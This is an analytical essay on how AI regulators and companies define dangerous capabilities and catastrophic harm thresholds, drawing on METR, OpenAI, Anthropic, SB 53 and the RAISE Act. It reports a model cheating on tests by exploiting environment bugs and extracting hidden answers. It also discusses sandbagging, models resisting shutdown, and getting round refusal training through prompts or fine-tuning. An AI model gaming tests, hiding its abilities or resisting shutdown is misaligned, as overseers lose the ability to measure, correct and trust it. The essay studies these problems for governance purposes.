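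A more serious assumption is that the committee knows the probabilities. It will have only estimates for a kind of attack that has never happened. Suppose it trusts two forecasters equally, and for a model that scores 70, one estimates 0.5 per cent and the other 8 per cent. The average is 4.25 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $42.5 million, so the safeguards are worth having even though one forecaster thinks they aren't. Uncertainty is therefore not in itself a reason to wait. But with forecasts so far apart, the committee has little basis for the exact position of the line and should expect to move it.

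The committee also has to decide what to count as a loss, which the calculation can't settle. Perhaps the $1 billion stands for 80 deaths, valued by the committee at $10 million each, and $200 million of damaged equipment. The second expert will ask how the people who were deceived are counted. If she convinces the others that deceiving so many people is as bad as another $1 billion of damage, the line falls from 70 to 60. If they think that deception is no loss when it causes no deaths or financial damage, the line stays at 70. The old disagreement about persuasion is now a disagreement about L, and it can move the line by ten points, whereas vagueness moved it by one or two.

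She may also refuse to name a price. Sunstein points out that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees, and that describing everything as "costs" and "benefits" hides some of these differences. A person can think it wrong to trick someone without having any view about how to express that wrong in dollars. The committee can still use the formula for deaths and damage and cover deception with a separate rule. It would have to say so, or readers will take a score below 70 to mean that nothing bad is likely to happen.

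### Scoring 69

Once a company knows that the limit is 70, it has a reason to aim for 69. If its model scores 72, the company can train it on scripts like those in the test until it stops asking for passwords there, while leaving it just as good at getting them from people elsewhere. Sunstein makes this complaint about rules in general, because their clear edges let people stay just outside them and do the same harm.

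Officials may avoid a rule too. Under the US Clean Air Act, listing a pollutant triggered such severe duties that the Environmental Protection Agency stopped listing pollutants. Similarly, if a score of 70 would delay a release by six months, a company's testers may prefer an easier version of the test or put off testing until after the launch.

Rules can also go out of date without anyone trying to evade them. Sunstein's example is the American restrictions on opening bank branches, which stopped making sense once there were cash machines. The committee's rule about passwords would also go out of date if employers replaced passwords with fingerprints.

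The usual remedy is what lawyers call a standard, which is a narrower sense of the word than in "safety standards". A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, settles most cases in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast, leaves much of the decision until someone applies it. If the law required companies to take reasonable care that their models don't help criminals, a company that had trained its model to pass the test would break the law whatever the score, and so would a company whose model was good at getting people's fingerprints.

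But standards give a lot of power to the people who apply them. In the early 1970s Jacksonville, Florida, had a vagrancy law that covered "habitual loafers" and people who strolled around without any lawful purpose. The police used it to arrest, among others, two white women travelling in a car with two black men. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck the law down, because people couldn't tell from it what was forbidden and the police could use it to arrest almost anyone. A regulator who enforces "reasonable care" could treat a company more harshly because it had criticised her. Even if she is fair, a company may have to spend a lot training a model before it learns what she considers reasonable.

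A broad standard doesn't avoid the contested question either. Sunstein notes that legislators could often set up a regulatory agency only by agreeing on a word like "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to specify it. If our two experts wrote "reasonable care" into the law, they could both agree to it, but a regulator who had taken no part in their discussion would have to settle their question about persuasion.

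Sunstein thinks that whether rules or standards are better depends on the situation and on who will apply them. A police force couldn't hold an inquiry into the speed of each of millions of drivers. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and they release them a few at a time, so a regulator with enough staff could examine every one. The case for standards is therefore stronger for these models than for traffic, and the speed at which models change strengthens it further. Rules, on the other hand, help companies plan. They also help a regulator who may be under pressure from powerful people to approve a particular model, because she can refuse more easily if she can point to a number that she didn't choose for the occasion.

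The committee can combine the two. It could presume that a model that scores 70 or more needs the safeguards, and allow the company to show that it doesn't. Below 70, the regulator could still require them if she had evidence that the model was dangerous, but she would have to publish her reasons. Speed limits work a little like this. A court may well excuse an ambulance driver who does 75 miles per hour in a 55 zone with a dying patient, but it won't excuse a man who was late for work. Under this rule, a company would gain little by training its model down to 69, provided the regulator could find out.

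## Dangerous capability

"Dangerous capability" combines a claim about what a model can do with a claim about the harm that could follow, and both can be disputed. The experts who disagree about persuasion accept the same trial results but disagree about the harm. Testers can also get very different answers about what a model can do, depending on what they count as doing it.

### If it tried, it would succeed

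In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries, to show what a definition of ability has to explain. Kevin may judge one vase correctly by luck, and he might fail with a hundred vases in a dark room but still do well in daylight. Even a perfect score would prove little if he had seen all the vases before and remembered their labels, or if the forgeries were in worse condition and he was only sorting by condition.

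The dark room illustrates the difference between competence, which is what Kevin can do, and performance, which is what he does on the day. Language models show the same difference, since asking a model to reason step by step often improves its answers without changing the model. Models can also remember the labels, as Kevin might. GPT-4, for example, had largely memorised a published set of questions about cause and effect that researchers were using to test its reasoning.

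Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of tasks when it tries. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This doesn't require a will or feelings.

One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is performing a particular task, such as addition. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when 34 becomes 35, and still answer 57 when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to always say 57 will fail the first part of the test. One told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may say 57 by luck, but it will probably say something else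 when the tester rewords the question.

This definition is useful for models that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with 100 harmful tasks, and it refuses 90 and succeeds at 9 of the other 10. The model succeeds at 9 per cent of all the tasks but 90 per cent of those it tries. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries and leaves its ability in place. Such training adjusts the model only slightly, and people can undo it with a little more training or get round it with a clever prompt.

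So the tester should record the capability, because a criminal who finds the right prompt could get the help. She shouldn't put much trust in the 90 per cent figure, though, since ten attempts is a small sample and the model may have refused the hardest tasks.

### The prompt nobody has found

On this definition, a tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Showing that it lacks the capability is harder, because she would have to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that might help. If she tries twenty prompts without success and someone else then finds one that works, the model had the capability all along. Evaluators call the search for these conditions elicitation, and if they do it badly, they can mistake a capable model for a harmless one.

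*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which someone can bring out by prompting a model or steering its internal activity, from absent ones, which need further training. The boundary isn't sharp, because testers can also use a little training to look for latent capabilities. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if very little training brings out a capability, the model probably had it already, and that the computation required could measure how hard the capability is to elicit. A standard could therefore specify how much effort testers must spend before reporting that they found nothing.

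A standard also has to specify what evaluators are testing. Companies often put a filter between a model and its users to block harmful answers. If the filter worked perfectly, the product would lack the dangerous capability, but the model would still have it. A regulator worried about misuse by ordinary customers can test the product, but one worried about theft of the model should test it without the filter, because thieves would run it without one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators identify the exact version they tested, along with the tools and number of attempts it was allowed. Two laboratories could follow this advice without agreeing on a general list of capabilities.

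The definition also leaves open how reliable "reliably" is. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of solving a problem only if its probability of success reaches a chosen level, which separates a stable ability from a lucky guess. That makes sense for someone who wants to use the model for accounting. For a harmful task, a much lower probability may be enough. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

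1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the required reliability were 50 per cent, this model would lack the capability, though a patient criminal would probably succeed with it. This matters most when he can see immediately which attempt worked, as when guessing a password, and much less when each failed attempt takes him a month in a laboratory. So testers can't always decide whether a model has a capability before considering whether the capability is dangerous, because the right level of reliability depends partly on how someone might use it.

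Harding and Sharadin's account of capability is closer to an explication than to a statement of what ability really is, although it gives conditions meant to be necessary and sufficient, as an essentialist might want. The tester still has to choose what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin also regard the boundary between a model and its surroundings as largely a convention, which evaluators should choose for its usefulness. They note that philosophers have never agreed on how to analyse human abilities, and that people who test models needn't wait for them to agree.

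### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

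The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
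|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis seems to support discarding the attempts, because a model that copies the expected answer isn't trying to solve the problem, just as Kevin isn't detecting forgeries when he remembers the labels. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the rule that best fits the definition gave the widest interval.

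Each way of scoring could suit a different purpose. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on the model to write software within the rules has good reason to count cheating as failure. But this scoring may underestimate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can get past restrictions may be most interested in the cheating itself, and would do better to test for it directly than to count it as success at programming.

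The choice can also affect how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It would presumably rank ahead of both at over 270 hours.

METR still concluded from the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. So METR could place the model below a high threshold without settling which of the three numbers was right. But the evidence was less independent than a successful test would have been, because OpenAI had supplied the other scores. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. If the model had been close to the threshold,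 evidence this rough might not have been enough.

### Whose hands it is in

The danger of a capability, like that of smallpox, depends partly on people's defences. It also depends on who can use the model, and when. An ability to find flaws in hospital software will help attackers if they get the model first, but it may make patients safer if the hospitals get the model a month earlier and repair the flaws.

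Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that cannot write a harmful program by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write one. A model may also give a correct answer that a novice doesn't know how to use.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) suggests a way to study part of this problem. It proposes testing a model on a task in three conditions: with no help on the earlier steps, with those steps done correctly, and with them done wrongly. Suppose a model planning a delivery has to read a distance off a map and then calculate the driving time. It gets the time right in 50 per cent of trials by itself, 90 per cent when given the correct distance, and 20 per cent when given a wrong one. A user who can read maps will get much more from this model than one who can't, so a tester who reports only the 50 per cent figure will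 underestimate what the model can do for an expert.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), an early and influential paper, tried to keep some of these complications out of the definition. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused the model or that it acted against its developers' intentions. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons.

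Assuming misuse makes the tester's job easier, because she doesn't have to predict how many criminals will use the model. It can also justify precautions before anyone has misused the model. But the harm would still depend on people's defences, and a regulator can't determine from a definition that assumes misuse alone whether restricting access would be enough.

### What OpenAI tracks

Companies now usually name particular harms and describe how much a model would have to contribute to them. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

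1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which the capability could cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale that the framework stipulates.
4. Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

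The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk and a Critical threshold for those that create a new kind of threat.

Whether a capability counts as new depends on what the model is compared with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Suppose that a novice with those tools would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and that each of five successive models raises the figure by 4 points, to 25 per cent with the fifth. Evaluators who compared each model only with its predecessor would see little change each time, and could miss the total rise of 20 points that a fixed 2021 baseline would show.

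Persuasion could fail several of the criteria. Propagandists were persuading people long before 2021, and the harm they do often builds up slowly. But whether a model's persuasion is new depends on how good the model is at it. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which thezvi quotes as describing a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. No propagandist has been able to do that, so someone could accept OpenAI's criteria and still think it was wrong to drop the whole category.

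### When nobody can measure it

Requiring that a risk be measurable seems to make what counts as dangerous depend on the available instruments. A town that tests its water only for poisons that cheap kits can detect hasn't shown that other poisons are harmless.

OpenAI's partial answer is that capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail the criteria can go into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting the same kind of thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding what it can do. Another is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. So the framework doesn't imply that a capability is safe just because nobody can measure it, and inclusion depends on whether OpenAI can construct a measure, even if it hasn't done so yet.

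The classification still affects what a company must do. A model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category must have adequate safeguards before release, whereas the framework lists only "potential responses" for the research categories. A company that was slow to develop a test could therefore delay its duty to have safeguards. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, makes the problem worse because it makes all of them harder to measure. OpenAI proposes finding ways of testing that overcome the hiding, or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do.

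Measurability may be a better criterion for deciding what sort of duty applies than for deciding whether one does. If testers can measure a risk well, a company can wait for a score before it acts. Otherwise, the company can take precautions that don't require a score, such as restricting the model's internet access or monitoring what it does.

### Known weapons and new ones

OpenAI defines its two biological thresholds by combining a type of user with a type of threat. A model reaches the High threshold if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

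Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Roughly, its CB-1 level concerns giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 level concerns help with novel ones. Each level describes a change in what someone could do, so neither needs a general theory of danger. Experts who disagree about whether persuasion is a dangerous capability can still discuss whether a model would bring about that change.

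The descriptions still leave some cases unclear. Biologists might disagree about whether a small modification of a known pathogen counts as novel. It is also unclear how to treat a model that makes experts much faster at producing a known threat, because OpenAI's High threshold is about novices and the part of its Critical threshold that mentions experts is about novel threats. Perhaps most experts could already do the work, so the model would add little, but a group that needs one month instead of twelve has a better chance of succeeding before the police find it. A committee could cover this case by adding a line about speed, without revising its idea of danger.

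OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement use more numbers. One way a model can reach the Critical level is by producing an improvement equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But researchers would still have to decide which models are a generation apart and how much of the speedup was due to the model being assessed.

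### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI's decision about its model GPT-6 Astra shows how a company applies a written threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

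On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out that Astra was at this level. Before it had decided whether Astra met the description, OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began to monitor all uses in which the model acts on its own. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computation.

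It decided on 1 September. OpenAI describes three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws. Because it might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI also built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol.
- During the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
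- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

The written description settled a good deal. Evaluators had to look for unknown flaws, so a perfect score on known ones could not be enough. The protection of the targets also mattered, so an attack on an old, neglected program would have counted for little. Because the description concerns what a model can do, the evaluators could test it in a special-access configuration that ordinary users don't get. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, but OpenAI still classified it as Critical. This fits the view that a model still has a capability that it usually declines to use.

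Other parts of the verdict required judgment. The description refers to "many" systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI reports involved one browser and one operating system. It is reasonable to generalize from two systems to many if the skill transfers, just as someone who opened two of the best locks in a shop could probably open most of the others. But the framework doesn't specify how many successes are enough or how different the systems must be. OpenAI wrote that it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

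OpenAI also had to interpret "without human intervention". Its announcement describes the threshold as covering attacks "without a person guiding each step", which sounds less demanding, since a person could step in occasionally without guiding every step. The newer wording may only be a plainer way of putting the same idea, but if evaluators relied on it, a model that needed occasional help could count as Critical when it would not have under the original.

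An essentialist definition of "dangerous" wouldn't have resolved either issue. A more exact description would have helped, such as one that required success against at least six of ten listed systems with no human help. It would also have let outsiders check the result. But testing ten systems takes longer than testing two, and developers might prepare a model to do badly on the listed systems. OpenAI partly avoided the problems caused by delay by strengthening its controls in August.

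OpenAI was judging its own model, so its incentives matter. The Critical verdict was inconvenient because it required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development as well as before release, which is some reason to think the verdict was sincere. It was more convenient for OpenAI to judge those safeguards sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the designation. The description of a Critical capability doesn't determine which safeguards are good enough, and outsiders have more reason to ask for independent evidence about the safeguards than about the verdict.

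OpenAI may change these descriptions when it finishes rewriting its framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* ties the revision to the company's models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. A company has good reason to revise a threshold once a model has reached it, because people then know more about how it should have been defined. But a company could also revise a threshold because it had become inconvenient. If OpenAI published how Astra and earlier models would fare under both versions, it would be easier to tell which had happened.

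### The definition California dropped

A draft of SB 53, the bill that became California's law on frontier AI, defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers removed that definition before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, reports that they had merged it into the definition of "catastrophic risk".

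The idea remains in the requirement that large developers publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This wording is close to Popper's advice to replace an abbreviation with the longer expression. It also makes the purpose of the adjective "dangerous" clearer, since a capability now matters legally because of the catastrophe it could contribute to.

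The new definition answers part of the question about persuasion. It requires both large-scale harm and one of several listed actions by the model, including extortion or theft by false pretences committed without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that talked people out of their savings on its own could therefore fall under the law if it did enough damage, but one that made people's politics more extreme probably would not. The lawmakers could draw that distinction without saying what makes a capability dangerous in general.

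The law leaves developers to set their own capability thresholds, so one might choose a level at which a model helps novices and another a level at which it helps experts. Both could comply, though their reports would be hard to compare. A regulator could still read the thresholds, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

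The committee lists the change among amendments that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits. Legislators may have removed the term as a political compromise, so its removal does not show that they considered definitions and rejected them. The episode does show that a legislature can impose duties concerning dangerous capabilities without defining them separately, provided that another term serves the same purpose.

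Companies may have to use more than one definition of "catastrophic risk." OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal requirements in mind, says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define the term differently and doesn't depend on the same computing thresholds. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under one document but not the other. That needn't be a contradiction, since a law and a company's internal rules can have different purposes, but an employee who reports that a model poses "no catastrophic risk" should say which document she is using.

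## Catastrophic harm

California's law defines "catastrophic risk" partly by how much harm could follow, but philosophers still disagree about what harm is. One of their hardest cases is whether a killer harms a victim whom a second killer would have killed anyway. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives a criminal help that another chatbot would also have given.

### The second gunman

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms you if and only if you would have been better off without it. The size of the harm is the difference:

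harm = well-being without the event − well-being with the event

This works well in many cases. If a thief intercepts a $10,000 cheque that you didn't know was in the post, you are no poorer than you were yesterday, but you are $10,000 poorer than you would have been. An account that only compared your life before and after the theft would miss the harm.

The usual objection is called pre-emption. Suppose a gunman shoots a man dead, but a second gunman would otherwise have killed him a minute later. Because the first shot cost the victim only a minute of life, the account implies that the first gunman hardly harmed him, which almost nobody believes.

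Some defenders accept this result and add that the gunman still did something terribly wrong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested considering the gunmen together, since the victim would have lived if both had stayed at home. But the second gunman never fired, so it seems odd to say he took part in harming anyone. Other philosophers drop the comparison and say that harming someone means putting him in a bad state, such as pain or injury. On that view, the second gunman's plans don't matter, but the thief who took your cheque may have done you no harm if you live comfortably without the money.

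In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley doubts that any analysis of harm will succeed. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman only failed to do him a favour. Bradley thinks that the other accounts also have serious faults, and that moral philosophers should replace harm with less problematic concepts. Others are still trying to repair the accounts, and one of them may succeed, but legislatures do not yet have an agreed analysis of harm to start from.

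### The same help from another chatbot

Suppose a man follows instructions from a chatbot, A, and kills 60 people with a nerve agent. If A had refused, he would have gotten the same instructions from B, another company's chatbot. On the counterfactual account, A's help didn't harm the victims, because they would have died anyway. If he had gone to B first, B's maker could have said the same about B's help.

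A regulator has to consider such cases before anyone is dead. Suppose the man has a 30 per cent chance of success if he can use either chatbot, and a 2 per cent chance if he can use neither. She can work out how much each safeguard would reduce his chance:

Only A refuses: 30 − 30 = 0 points

Only B refuses: 30 − 30 = 0 points

Both refuse: 30 − 2 = 28 points

Each company can truthfully tell her that its own safeguards would make no difference. If she accepts this from both, she gives up a 28-point reduction. OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 avoids this mistake because it leaves out all later models at once.

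But a rule for AI companies won't remove a library book from the shelves, and if the book's instructions are as easy to follow as the chatbot's, a refusal by the chatbot saves nobody. The regulator therefore does need a counterfactual. She should compare what would happen if every company she can regulate followed the rule with what would happen if none did. She can do this without deciding whether A harmed the victims.

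Courts also decide cases without an analysis of harm. They convict the first gunman of murder regardless of when the second would have fired. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a case in which a railway's fire had merged with other fires before burning a man's property. It approved a jury instruction that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage, even if another fire might have done the same. One good reason for such a rule is that without it, two careless people could both escape liability by blaming each other.

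### California's definition, clause by clause

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

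Because the definition concerns risk, it can apply before anyone has been hurt. It gives no minimum probability. A model with a one in a thousand chance of killing 20,000 people could pose a catastrophic risk, if that chance is "material", while a model almost certain to kill 40 people would not, even though the expected number of deaths from the first is 20. The words "development" and "storage" make the definition cover models that nobody outside the company can use, which makes sense because someone could steal one.

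The phrase "materially contribute" is one of two parts of California's law that deal with pre-emption. On the natural reading, a model can contribute to deaths that would have happened without it. The man in the example followed A's instructions, so A contributed to the deaths regardless of what B would have told him.

The other half is an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore excuse its chatbot by pointing to the library book, but not to a rival's chatbot. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shortens the quoted phrase to "another source", which would have let A's maker and B's maker each cite the other's chatbot.

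This roughly matches the comparison the regulator needed, but not perfectly. Thousands of people may already have downloaded a model that anyone can run at home. A new rule can't remove that model any more than it can remove the book, yet the model's existence wouldn't excuse A. The meaning of "substantially similar form" is also open to dispute, since a paper written for chemists is not much like a patient tutor who corrects a beginner's mistakes. And the exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't protect a company whose model broke into a bank by itself, even if there were other ways to break in.

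The count treats deaths and serious injuries alike, so 51 serious injuries would be enough but 50 deaths would not. Exceeding either the limit for people or the limit for property is enough, but an incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, so if an attack did $200 million of damage to an airline's computers and the airline's shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count.

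The model must also do something on a list:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list covers a model that helps a human poisoner but probably not one that helps a human hacker, because the cyberattack has to be the model's own conduct. The bill's July 2025 text, which the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed for an earlier hearing, had included assisting in a cyberattack. The two kinds of help could kill equally many hospital patients, so the nature of catastrophe seems unlikely to explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that legislators narrowed several definitions to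 meet opponents' concerns.

The law also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion concerns what a state should regulate rather than how bad the harm is, and a definition written for a state law has to take the limits of state regulation into account.

### Fifty people, a hundred or ten million

Other documents use quite different figures. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and it defined "critical harm" as starting at 100 people killed or seriously injured. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December with amendments that brought it close to California's law, and Gluck describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

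The amendments also removed two conditions about causation. The earlier text required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in causing it. The first condition could have excluded many serious risks, because even a very dangerous model might have only a small chance of helping someone kill a hundred people.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), were concerned with much larger disasters. They wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would be a global catastrophe,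 that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not, and that their definition was vague in between.

| Document | Term | People | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Safety plans, reports and later audits |
| SB 53 as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety plans and reports |
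| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Safety plans and a ban on some releases |
| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety plans and reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Choosing capabilities to track and guard against |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Meeting legal requirements |
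| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million is enough | $10 trillion is enough | Marking out a field of research |

The thresholds differ largely because they serve different purposes. Scholars who study threats to civilisation need a threshold that excludes large factory explosions. A state needs a lower one, because waiting for 10 million deaths before asking companies for a plan would be far too late. SB 53 itself uses different thresholds for different duties. A company must plan for risks to more than 50 people, but it must report an incident in which it lost control of a model and one person was injured.

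But purpose doesn't explain everything. California halved the number of people in its definition between July and September 2025, although the bill was mainly about safety plans and reports in both versions. Dividing each definition's money figure by its number of people also gives strange results. The July text implies $10 million per person, and the enacted text implies $20 million. OpenAI's figure is $100 million per person if "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, while Bostrom and Ćirković's is $1 million.

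No single view of how harm to people compares with loss of money could produce all these figures. This isn't a serious fault, because the two amounts don't have to be equally bad. A smoke alarm can have a second sensor for heat without anyone having to decide what temperature is as bad as a certain amount of smoke. The legislators needed two thresholds that seemed high enough to exclude ordinary accidents, and they probably settled on round numbers by negotiation.

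A state also has some reason to use the same number as another state, because a company that sells the same model in California and New York could then write one assessment for both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often held up legislation. At least for laws that impose similar duties, agreeing on a number seems more important than whether it is 50 or 100.

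### From writing a plan to stopping a model

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which applied California's figures to a different duty. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

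Some critics criticized the numerical thresholds. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not step in if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill left out AI-powered fraud. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. The same joke could be made about any threshold, because some harm will always fall just below it.

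A better objection, from Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, is that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Officials can already use American export controls without predicting 51 casualties. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its own models that June because of these controls and restored it on 1 July.

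Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the threshold came directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for harm below it, and that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His point about export controls is hard to reconcile with reports that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model, so the text would at least need to be clearer.

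Cimino was right about where the numbers came from. But as reporters described the draft, other parts of the definition had changed:

| | California's law | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological |
| Crimes by the model | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft | Cyberattack |
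| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Consequence | The company plans, publishes and reports | A judge may halt the model |

A model that guided amateurs through making a nerve agent would fall under California's definition but would not meet the draft's condition for blocking, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

The change of duty would have mattered even if the wording had been identical. A company writing a plan will run much the same tests and consider much the same safeguards whether an attack would kill 20 people or 200, whereas a judge who may halt a model only above 50 deaths has to decide which is right. Suppose evaluators think that an amateur using the model could release a toxin and kill between 10 and 500 people. That is ample reason to write a plan, but in court the company's lawyer will argue that the number is 10, which is below the threshold.

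"Imminent" could be an even greater obstacle. An attacker might need six months to prepare after the model has helped him, so the deaths would not be imminent while halting the model could still prevent them. A court could avoid this by reading "imminent" as describing the help rather than the deaths, but it would be safer for the bill to say so.

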